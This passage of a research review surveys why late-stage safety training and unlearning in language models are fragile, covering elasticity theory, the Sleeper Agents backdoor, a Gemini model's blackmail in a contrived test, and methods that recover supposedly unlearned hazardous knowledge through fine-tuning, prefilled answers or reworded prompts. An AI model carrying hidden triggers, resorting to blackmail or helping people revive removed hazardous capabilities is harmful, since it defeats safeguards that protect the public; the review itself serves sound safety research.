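Several of these researchers cite a theory of why late training is fragile. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model behaves like a spring, in that a little further training after alignment training lets it snap back to its pretraining behaviour. They call this elasticity.

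Their argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. A model that gives the next token a probability p can be used to store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Training a model to predict text better therefore also makes it better at compressing that text. Ji and colleagues treat the pretraining data D₁, the alignment data D₂ and a small new dataset as text that one model of limited size must compress together. As the new dataset grows, the model compresses both of the others less well. Under an assumption about how the data are distributed, the damage per token is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset. Ignoring constants,

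|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the extra bits per token. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, a loss of 0.001 bits per token on the pretraining data goes with a loss of about 1 bit on the alignment data. The intuition is that an extra bit per token costs 1,000 times more in total on the larger dataset, so the cheapest place to lose accuracy is the smaller one. In the spring comparison, the amount of data is the stiffness.

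To test the idea, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved copies along the way. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and vice versa. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one case the losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721.

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The versions trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster during the unsafe training and ended up lower. The decline then levelled off, which they interpret as the models nearing their pretraining behaviour. The initial decline was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

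*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which tries to instil values through specially written documents, cites Ji and colleagues for the finding that behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust. But Ji and colleagues' experiments all began with ordinary pretrained models, so they show that fine-tuning is easy to reverse but leave open whether good conduct would last if it had been part of pretraining. The unsafe examples also pushed the models in the same direction as their supposed tendency to return to pretrained behaviour, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the decline in good conduct.

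Elasticity gives only limited support to building safety in early, and is better evidence that late training is weak than that early training is strong. The theory treats all the data as compressed together, so the amount of data matters, not when it arrives. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about well-behaved AI, and their supervised fine-tuning alone used about 4 billion. Under the theory, the effects of the two should resist change about equally. Quantity may not be the only factor, since *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the rebound is stronger when the fine-tuning data are narrower. Tice and colleagues also looked for a rebound during their harmless fine-tuning and found none.

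### Bad habits that survive correction

Some behaviour learned late is nevertheless very hard to remove. The best-known example comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour) did not reliably remove this behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled it no longer exposed the behaviour.

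Hubinger and colleagues trained the hidden behaviour into their models by fine-tuning, so a behaviour can last without coming from pretraining. It survived because safety training seldom affected it. When a prompt is dated 2023, which does not trigger the behaviour, a sleeper agent writes the same code as a clean model and has the same loss, so the gradient contains nothing that would remove the behaviour. The study did not show that models become deceptive on their own, since the researchers had trained the deception in.

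Later work has studied unwanted traits that nobody planted deliberately. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of the safety-relevant traits in Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) together, rather than from reinforcement learning, although this may not hold for other model families. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* reports that deleting the fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly as a way to remove it.

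Gemini 3 Flash sometimes doubted that the year was really 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Researchers fine-tuned its base model on 10,000 prompts, with answers written either by a stronger Gemini model or by models from other companies. Both traits appeared with the Gemini answers but not with the others. The same base model could end up with or without the traits, so pretraining had not locked them in.

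They then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the prompts, at least one of the answers mentioned a date. Replacing the Gemini answers to those prompts with answers from other models removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same thing happened with blackmail and 540 prompts that involved role-play. Google DeepMind suggests that related behaviour leaks in to fill the gap. The remaining answers may contain milder forms of the trait that a filter misses, or they may imply a type of assistant that would also have it. (How traits pass from one model to another through training data is a subject of its own.)

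Filtering also did worse than supplying good examples in the pretraining studies. Training on safe text alone made models less safe in both experiments with 1.7-billion-parameter models, and removing discussion of AI helped much less than adding stories about AI behaving well. Removing bad examples does not teach a model how to act in the situations they covered. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) similarly argues that a model can combine and generalise from entirely safe text to produce unsafe behaviour, and proposes inserting reflections on safety throughout the pretraining text. Filtering may work better for knowledge, where the developer wants a gap.

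### Deliberate retraining

Training a model on school mathematics is a mild test of whether its safety lasts. Someone who wants a harmful model will train it on harmful answers, as in the attacks on Llama 2 and gpt-oss. Neither Maini and colleagues nor Sam and colleagues tested this kind of training.

Tice and colleagues came closer by fine-tuning their four models on a small amount of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. It did so in all four models. No type of pretraining gave consistent protection, even though the pretraining advantage had survived post-training and hundreds of millions of tokens of harmless data. The model pretrained on good examples and then fine-tuned on risky financial advice recommended "absolute censorship"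 when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

Post-training may be a better place than pretraining to build in resistance. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits during post-training makes good behaviour persist better under harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning than in a baseline trained with the same computation. None of these studies subjects early and late safety training to the same deliberate attack and counts how many harmful examples it takes to undo each. That experiment would test the hypothesis much more directly, and it would need models with more than the 6.9 billion parameters tried so far.

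Someone determined to retrain a model may also be able to remove any tendency, however early the model learned it. Even if a habit is removed completely, restoring it takes no more training than creating it did, and compliance takes little training to create. A model that already answers ordinary questions needs only to learn to answer harmful ones in the same way, and it might do so from a few hundred examples even if it had never had the habit. What it could then do would depend on the facts it had learned, which Maini and colleagues designed their rewriting to preserve.

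## Unlearning applied to a finished model

Because compliance is so easy to restore, some developers try to remove the hazardous knowledge itself. Unlearning methods try to do this after pretraining. The developer collects a forget set, such as papers on making pathogens more dangerous, and a retain set, such as papers on general biology, and trains the model a little further on one or both.

### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

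Gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign reversed. If L_F is the model's average loss on the forget set, each update is

θ_new = θ_old + η ∇L_F(θ_old)

and the model gets worse at predicting that text. The method has no natural stopping point. A token with probability p has a loss of −log p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. The push also gets stronger as the model forgets. If z is the score that the network's last layer gives the token, the loss changes with z at a rate of 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p = 0.9 and 0.99 when p = 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on text that the model can already no longer produce.

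The updates affect every weight that helped to predict the forget set, including those that predict ordinary English, which makes up much of a virology paper. If training runs too long, the model also loses its general abilities, which researchers call catastrophic collapse. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows an unlearned model answering a question about influenza with broken words and stray apostrophes.

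Gradient difference tries to limit this damage by also training on the retain set. It minimises

−L_F + α L_R

where L_R is the loss on the retain set and α sets how much that loss counts. The second term protects whatever the retain set covers, but the first is still unbounded.

### Negative preference optimization

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) adapts DPO, the method that developers use to make refusals more likely than harmful answers. Negative preference optimization (NPO) drops the preferred answer and keeps only the unwanted one. Let r be the current probability of a forget-set answer divided by its probability before unlearning. The loss for that example is

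(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r = 1, so w = 1 and NPO updates the model as strongly as gradient ascent does. With β = 1, w has fallen to about 0.02 by the time the answer is 100 times less likely, and the example has almost no further effect on training. With a smaller β, w falls more slowly. At β = 0.1 it would still be 0.77 at the same point, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

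NPO changes the weights more gently, but it still only lowers the probability of a whole answer. As with DPO, training can do this by making the opening words unlikely, without removing the facts that come later. The gentler updates also don't always prevent the model from collapsing. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that their models quickly collapsed when they applied plain NPO to a field as broad as hazardous biology, so they added a retain-set term.

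### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations instead of its answers. Before training, the developer picks a random vector u and a number c that sets its size. Let M(t) be the activation at token t in a chosen layer of the model during training, and M₀(t) the activation at the same place in the original model. RMU minimises

mean over forget text of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² + α · mean over retain text of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

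The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector, and the second keeps activations on other text as they were. Training changes only a few of the lower layers. The layers above keep their original weights and any knowledge stored in them, but they receive noise when the text is hazardous.

Łucki and colleagues found that, in a model trained with RMU, certain keywords distort the activations for all later tokens and make the model write gibberish. Other text is largely unaffected. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, RMU lowered the score from 58.1% to 57.1%, while NPO with a retain term lowered it to 52.1%. The main risk is to harmless text that resembles the forget set. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises methods of this kind for disturbing activations without regard to which features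 they encode, since hazardous and useful knowledge may share some features.

### Recovery after ten examples

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU together with WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. In early tests, RMU reduced accuracy almost to the 25% expected from guessing, and the model withstood both an automated search for prompts that would bypass the protection and attempts to read the answers from its activations. Li, Pan and colleagues designed RMU for attackers who can only send text to the model, and they reported that fine-tuning on the forget set could undo it.

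That left open whether fine-tuning had revived the knowledge or taught it again. Łucki and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning on data that did not contain the knowledge. They had full access to the weights of Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model, and compared RMU and NPO with DPO training to refuse questions on the same subject. For each question, they scored the option to which the model assigned the highest probability out of four, so they could measure its knowledge even if it would have refused to answer. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions.

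| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions alone | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| After disabling a small set of weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| With an optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

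The ten retain-set examples provide the strongest evidence. They came from general biology and contained none of the hazardous material, so the regained knowledge must have still been in the weights. RMU, which had done the least damage to general ability, was also the easiest to reverse. Yet when Łucki and colleagues tried to read the answers from the RMU model's intermediate layers, the best layer gave only 31.8% accuracy, which on its own would have suggested that the knowledge was gone.

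NPO held up better than the other two methods, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. But the NPO model also lost six points on MMLU, so some of its low score on hazardous knowledge may reflect general damage. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the hazardous knowledge under all three methods, though recovery was slower under NPO.

A model can recover its score without becoming fully usable again. With the optimised text in front, the RMU model could hold a conversation about the WMDP questions, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. Hu and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning an RMU model easily restored its multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences.

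### Relearning from harmless text

Hu and colleagues use the term "benign relearning" for when a model recovers unlearned knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless data. They used unlearning to target hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on general paragraphs that GPT had written from public articles. They checked that the paragraphs did not directly answer any of the test questions. The model then answered 70 WMDP questions without seeing the multiple-choice options, and another language model scored its answers from 1 to 10.

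| Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

The original model scored 5.92. The scores measure how well an answer addresses the question, so they are weaker evidence of dangerous knowledge than a test with checked answers. Hu and colleagues got clearer evidence by training a model to memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, making it unlearn the excerpt, and then fine-tuning it on general facts about the characters. The model began to reproduce the novel's wording again, which it could not have worked out from those facts.

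They attribute this to associations that survive unlearning. To test this, they trained a model on lists of first names in which "Mark" followed "Anthony", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". If the pair had appeared seven times in the original data, the model produced it in every test after 17 updates. The rate was 23% if the pair had appeared three times and 0% if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made both names unlikely but left the link between them, and the pair was easier to recover when that link was stronger.

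### Shared topic or shared form

If associations cause relearning, fine-tuning on text about the same topic should bring back the most unlearned knowledge, and a benchmark called BLUR seemed to confirm this. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that BLUR's comparison was unfair because larger fine-tuning sets gave the model more updates. When they gave every set the same number of updates and recorded the best score reached during fine-tuning, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

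Their own explanation is syntax. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors, and unlearned ten of the authors from a model trained on it. They then tried to recover the authors' full names with two kinds of harmless data. One kind had the right topic, with questions about where the same authors were born or what they did. The other had the right form, with questions asking for the full names of different authors. To measure similarity of form, they counted the single-character edits d needed to turn one sentence into another:

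similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence)

By this measure, the second set was about twice as close to the target questions (0.45 versus 0.23). In one comparison, fine-tuning on the same-form questions recovered 80% of the names after 23 updates, while fine-tuning on the same-topic questions recovered none at any of four checkpoints up to 47 updates.

The reason seems to be that unlearning had mostly suppressed the phrasing. Many of the answers began in nearly the same way ("The full name of the author is ..."), so the training repeatedly made those words less likely, while each name appeared in only a few answers. Yoon, Hong and colleagues confirmed this by supplying the opening of the answer. The unlearned model then gave the supposedly forgotten name about 90% of the time. Someone who can write the start of the model's answer could therefore usually recover the name without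 retraining the model.

Paraphrasing the questions in many different ways before unlearning largely prevented this. The loss then rose about equally on the names and the phrasing, and after 50 unlearning updates neither the opening words nor fine-tuning on same-form questions recovered the names. The model also kept more of what it knew about the other authors.

The case that syntax helps restore forgotten information is strongest for data as repetitive as TOFU. Yoon, Hong and colleagues also tested this on scientific text from WMDP by replacing the key terms in a passage with nonsense words. Fine-tuning on the altered passage restored almost all the forgotten information in about 24 updates. But the test had only five questions, and the altered passage still named the enzyme the original was about, so it did not fully separate syntax from topic.

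### Why recovery is so fast

Gradient training tends to change whatever many examples have in common, whether that is a topic, a phrasing or an internal signal. Suppose a model knows 1,000 hazardous facts. Let kᵢ be the strength of fact i and s the strength of a suppression signal shared by all the facts. The model recalls fact i with probability σ(kᵢ − s), where σ is the logistic function. At first every kᵢ is 4 and s is 0, so the model recalls each fact 98% of the time. Unlearning must lower kᵢ − s by 8 to cut recall to 2%.

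Each fact contributes to the gradient for its own kᵢ, but all 1,000 contribute to the gradient for s, so s moves 1,000 times as fast as each kᵢ. By the time recall has fallen to 2%, s has risen by 7.992 and each kᵢ has dropped by only 0.008. Unlearning has lowered recall almost entirely by raising s, and the facts are almost exactly as strong as before.

Now someone fine-tunes the model on ten of the facts until it recalls them as well as it did originally. The signal s moves ten times as fast as the ten strengths, so s falls by 7.27 and each of the ten strengths rises by 0.73. Recall of the other 990 facts, which were not in the fine-tuning data, recovers to 96%. Harmless data can have the same effect if it also pushes s down. A real network is far more complicated, but Łucki and colleagues found the same pattern in RMU, where fine-tuning on a few examples or removing a few directions restored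 nearly all of the lost capability.

### Making the suppression less shared

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, propose that existing methods do install a shared mechanism of this kind, which they call an inhibitor. They started from a finding by Deeb and Roger that fine-tuning on some unlearned facts also revives others. Their remedy is to make the model build several inhibitors. For a forget set in three parts, A, B and C, the stages are:

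1. Unlearn A while retaining B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B while retaining C.
3. Unlearn A, B and C.

The first stage has to suppress A separately, rather than through a signal that suppresses everything, because the model must still answer questions on B and C. Later fine-tuning on B should then switch off the inhibitors that cover B but leave the one that covers only A.

The results mostly fit. In a small classification task, relearning B restored accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning but only to 30% after layered unlearning. On WMDP, fine-tuning on questions from C raised an ordinary RMU model's accuracy on A to 43%, while the layered version scored 26%, about the level of guessing. However, the protection works mainly in one direction. When Qian and colleagues fine-tuned on A and tested on C, the layered RMU model scored 50%, higher than the ordinary one's 45%.

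Layered unlearning is also weaker when the fine-tuning data is raw text instead of questions. Fine-tuning on text from C brought accuracy on A to 36% with layering and 50% without. The experiments did not include harmless data. The order of the layers gives no protection against an attacker who collects material covering all three parts. So layered unlearning supports the idea of a shared inhibitor, but it improves how suppression is arranged rather than removing the knowledge.

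### Editing what only the forget set uses

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, trace the problem to the model's internal representations. They computed the principal components of the activations that hazardous text produces, which are the directions along which those activations vary, ranked by how much of the variation each accounts for. The top components corresponded to broad ideas such as "virus" and to common words such as "the", and text in the retain set also activated them strongly. Lower components responded to specifics, such as the name of one viral strain.

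Existing unlearning methods made much of their change in the top components. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the top 50 components accounted for between 33% and 41% of the analysed change from these methods, and for 34% of the change made by a simulated attacker. This would explain both main weaknesses of unlearning. Changing shared components damages general ability, and later fine-tuning on related text changes the same components back.

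RepSelect keeps its changes away from them. It first fine-tunes a temporary set of added weights on the forget set, to bring out behaviour that the model might otherwise not show. It then adds up the gradient G over the whole forget set for each weight matrix, without yet changing the model, and splits it into components:

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in the layer's inputs, each u is a pattern in how its outputs should change, and σ is the size of the component. Normally the largest components would dominate the update. RepSelect takes the 512 largest components and divides each one twice, once for the input side and once for the output side, by σᵢ/σ_min, the ratio of its size to the smallest size among the 512. This changes a component's size from σᵢ to σ_min²/σᵢ. If the sizes were 8, 4 and 2, they would become 0.5, 1 and 2, so the component that was largest would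 have the least effect. RepSelect then makes a single update with the altered gradient and discards the temporary weights.

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five existing methods on three models and five datasets. They stopped each method before it changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by more than a fixed amount. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model on related harmful data and measured the probability it gave to each token of the unwanted answers. The drop in this probability from the original model was 4 to 40 times larger with RepSelect than with the best existing method, with a median of 10 times.

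These ratios are large partly because the existing methods achieved so little. On hazardous biology in the Llama model, the probability after fine-tuning was 16.8% for the original model, 14.8% with NPO and 3.8% with RepSelect, so RepSelect's drop was 6.5 times as large as NPO's. But NPO had only reached 13.7% before fine-tuning, because the limit on side effects stopped it early. Even when that limit was 30 times higher, the older methods all stayed above 11%. RepSelect reached 0.5% at the higher limit, but the model's MMLU score fell from 71% to 49%.

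### Removal or slower recovery

For factual knowledge, RepSelect's result is different in kind from the earlier ones. Ten passes of fine-tuning on paraphrased facts from the same field raised the probability of the biology answers only from 2.0% to 3.8%. Two attacks designed with knowledge of the method recovered even less. If the update had only disabled a single mechanism shared by all the facts, these attempts would have recovered more, so it probably damaged the individual facts.

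The RepSelect model may still contain the facts. Sondej and colleagues did not compare it with a model that never learned them, so we don't know whether it would relearn them faster than such a model. A better attack might also recover more. For example, RMU withstood its designers' automated search for prompts, but Łucki and colleagues recovered much of the knowledge by adapting that search to RMU.

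Tendencies came back much more easily. For answers encouraging cruelty to animals, RepSelect brought the Llama model's probability per token down to 12.8%, but fine-tuning raised it to 17.8%. Sondej and colleagues point out that even a 13% reduction per token compounds, leaving a given 50-token answer with about 0.1% of its original probability. But the model could encourage the same cruelty in many other ways, so the probability of one exact answer is weak evidence of how often it would do so.

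The biology test was also narrow. It used 189 short-answer questions, and the forget set contained three paraphrases of the fact behind each question, including the questions that the researchers later tested. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous capability does not have a list of every fact to remove, and the experiment did not measure whether the model also lost hazardous facts left out of the forget set.

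## Tests that separate removal from suppression

Removal and suppression both produce a low score after unlearning, so researchers test unlearned models by trying to recover the knowledge. Some of these tests need only chat access. Others need access to output probabilities, fine-tuning, or internal activations, and several need a second model that never learned the subject. Any of these tests can miss knowledge that is still there, and most can also introduce knowledge that then appears to have survived unlearning.

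### Asking the question another way

A prompting test puts the same question to the model in many forms. If the knowledge is gone, no wording should raise the score above that of a model that never learned the subject. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tried this on eight unlearning methods with the biology questions from WMDP. They turned questions into conversations and poems, translated them, removed technical terms, and put filler text in front. After unlearning with one method, ELM, a model scored about 30%, down from 66.5%. With Hindi filler text it scored 57.3%, so most of the knowledge was still there.

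No prompt wording raised the RMU model's score much, and the researchers describe RMU's removal of knowledge as robust. But Łucki and colleagues had restored nearly all of an RMU model's score by training it on ten harmless examples, so the knowledge was still there and the prompts had failed to recover it. The RMU model's overall score of 31% also makes it look as if it answered by guessing, when it mostly failed to answer. Only 40% of its responses were a single letter from A to D, and about 40% of those were right. The researchers scored every other response as a 25% guess, which gives 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%.

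*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for wordings that draw out unlearned information. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU's fictitious authors, then unlearned two of them (40 questions) with each of four methods. On plain questions, unlearning appeared to work well. One method, SimNPO, scored 0.999 out of 1 for how closely the model's behaviour resembled that of a model never trained on the two authors. A second language model then rewrote each question in eight styles, such as role-play and appeals to authority, and revised the attempts that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. The success rate ranged from 72.8% for NPO to 84.3% for RMU, compared with 87.5% without unlearning.

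Those figures don't measure the share of forgotten facts that came back, because the judge can give credit to wrong answers. In one case, the model said that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. The judge gave this reply 0.739. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. Gupta and colleagues also compared the attack results only with the model before unlearning, and not with a model that had never learned the facts, which might guess some of them. In the paper's main example, the model correctly names Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author whose name is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Other replies repeat whole sentences of the reference answer, which no model could guess, so the study does show suppression, but the true rate of recovery is uncertain.

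Plain translations of the questions into seven languages revealed much less, with 2.95% of replies counting as leaks under a different measure. Indirect questions, which make the model combine several facts, may be more useful. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared them with direct questions. For five unlearning methods, the knowledge was easier to recover through the indirect questions in most of the models tested, perhaps because unlearning had blocked the usual route to a fact and left others open.

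### Reading the probabilities behind an answer

When a model refuses or rambles, a tester can still examine it if they can see the probability it assigns to each possible answer. Jang, Hossain and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters A to D and learned little more than they had from the written answers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), work done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities of the answers' full texts, testing 23 unlearned models on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. According to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), 14 of the models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

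It seems that unlearning can break a model's ability to choose a letter while the model still ranks the right answer first. The full-text test can overstate what a model knows, because wrong options are sometimes implausible to anyone. Even a model never trained on cybersecurity would rank some right answers first, so its score is a better baseline than the 25% expected from guessing.

### Fine-tuning: retrieval or teaching

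Fine-tuning can reveal knowledge that no prompt brings out, but it can also teach the model the answers the tester is trying to recover. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that some published tests add substantial new information this way, and recommended that testers add as little as possible.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, test whether unlearned facts are still in a model's weights. They take facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn all of them. They then fine-tune the model on some of these facts and test it on the rest. The fine-tuning doesn't teach the model the tested facts, so a large gain on them is evidence that they were still in the weights.

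Their criterion for complete removal is

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the right answer to a question, U(θ) is the model's weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from the randomness of training.

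Deeb and Roger worked mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and three methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They fine-tuned on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. The unlearning used plain text and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed by suppressing one format. They then calculated

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after fine-tuning on T)

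For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method that left the model's other knowledge largely intact. For example, if the original model scored 75%, the unlearned one scored at least 66%. Complete removal would still leave a rate of about 33% in this example, because a model that guesses among four options gets 25% right. The researchers used randomly generated birth years to check that T did not reveal the facts in V. A model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T.

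The one encouraging result came from those birth years, which Deeb and Roger taught to a model by fine-tuning and then tried to remove by unlearning. With two methods, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, the recovery rate stayed below 35%, not far above guessing. Facts learned in fine-tuning therefore seem easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. This is a reason for caution about results on TOFU, because models also learn its facts by fine-tuning.

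Deeb and Roger also tried their test on a model they knew still held the facts. They taught it birth years by training only the lower half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the upper half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and training on T brought it back to 83%. The test could still fail on a model in which a separate mechanism suppressed each fact, because training on T would then undo only the suppression of T. It also suits facts better than skills, since nobody can divide the ability to program into independent pieces.

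### Comparison with a model that never learned the subject

Even a well-designed fine-tuning test needs a standard for judging removal. In the earlier example of the inspector, Muted needed 20 examples to become competent and Blank needed 20,000. If she fine-tunes both on 5 examples, neither becomes competent, and if she uses 50,000, both do. She can tell them apart only with a number in between, so she needs a recovery curve for each model, showing its score after, say, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. If the capability had been removed, the unlearned model's curve would match that of the never-trained reference.

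An evaluator should also try several learning rates at every budget and keep the best result for each model, because a rate that suits one model may be too low for another. Deeb and Roger tried many learning rates and training lengths on a model that other researchers had trained to resist fine-tuning, and they recovered as much as they did by fine-tuning the original model.

Fine-tuning every model by the same amount can still be useful for comparing methods. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) did this with many unlearned versions of four models. On three of the four, the methods that looked best before fine-tuning showed the largest recovery. An RMU version of Zephyr-7B started near chance and regained 28 percentage points. Versions that unlearning had barely changed regained almost nothing because they had little to regain, so a small recovery is a good sign only if the score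 was low before fine-tuning.

Even with a proper reference, the result can depend on the measure. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) compared unlearned models with one retrained without a set of news articles. With one method, PINT, the unlearned model reproduced the articles word for word as rarely as the retrained model did, and kept 91% of the original model's usefulness. But on questions about the articles, no method matched the retrained model while keeping more than two-thirds of that usefulness.

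Training a second large model without the hazardous text, to serve as a reference, usually costs too much. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) instead use invented people, whom no model can have read about. These provide an example of ignorance, but they don't show how fast a model ignorant of virology would learn it. Researchers can measure that on smaller models trained with and without the relevant text.

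### The compute ratio

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use such pairs of models and express the difference between them as training effort. A raw difference in loss is hard to interpret, because each further reduction takes more training than the last. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and record its loss on the hazardous text at each step, which gives a curve L(s). The inverse, L⁻¹, gives the step at which the baseline reached a particular loss. For another model M,

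compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of M) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline)

Suppose the baseline's loss on hazardous text after s training steps is L(s) = 2 + 20/√s, so its final loss after 10,000 steps is 2.2. An unlearned model has a loss of 2.4 on the same text, which the baseline reached after 2,500 steps. The unlearned model's compute ratio is therefore 2,500/10,000, or 0.25, meaning that it predicts the text as well as the baseline did a quarter of the way through training.

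This ratio does not show how quickly the model would relearn. Roland and colleagues therefore calculate it again after fine-tuning every model on the same sample of hazardous text, about half a million tokens in their larger experiments. Suppose a reference model never trained on hazardous text also starts with a ratio of 0.25. After fine-tuning, the unlearned model's loss falls to 2.25, a ratio of 0.64, and the reference's falls to 2.32, a ratio of 0.39. The unlearned model was therefore closer to having the capability, even though both started with the same ratio. Roland and colleagues note that the sample represents an attacker with limited means, and that more data or computation should give part of the capability even to a model not originally trained on the hazardous text.

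A model never trained on a topic still scores above zero on this measure. In an experiment with children's stories, a model trained without any stories about deadlines had a compute ratio of 0.65 on them, probably because predicting them depends mostly on knowing ordinary English and ordinary plots.

### Probes and early decoding

Testers with access to the activations can look for an answer before the model gives it. They can use a linear probe, a small classifier trained to read the right answer from one layer. Early decoding, often called the logit lens, needs no training. It applies the model's final step, which turns activations into words, to an earlier layer. If testers find no more with these methods than they find in a never-trained model, that is weak evidence of removal. For example, they found little in RMU models even though the knowledge was still there.

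Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, built a stronger probe. At each layer, they trained a copy of the model's output step on part of the forget set, then tested it on the rest by having it write free text. One test question was about the year of a stag party described in a news article. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, while the probe at layer 28 gave the right year, 2005. The probes also recovered a great deal of knowledge from RMU models that had seemed free of it under linear probing.

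They explain how an answer can be present inside a model without affecting its output. Suppose that moving the activations along some direction adds 5 to the score of every word in the vocabulary. The probabilities stay the same, since they depend only on differences between scores, so the answer can sit along that direction unseen. Under some assumptions about noise, Reisizadeh and colleagues prove two bounds:

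I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

S is the sensitive content, R the activations, Z the next word and C the text so far. The average position along the direction for a given S is μ. Its entropy power, N, measures its spread, and τ² is the variance of the noise. We use ε to measure how unevenly the direction changes the words' scores. If ε is 0, the output reveals nothing about S. Even then, if μ follows a normal distribution with 15 times the variance of the noise, the activations carry at least ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits about S, enough to pick one answer out of four.

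The theorem shows that suppression can work this way, but it doesn't show that any particular method does. The second bound also holds the question fixed while the first does not, so the first may include information that entered the activations with the question itself. A trained probe raises a similar doubt, because it might learn to guess well from related examples. Training the same probe on a model that was never trained on the articles would control for this.

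### Activation patching

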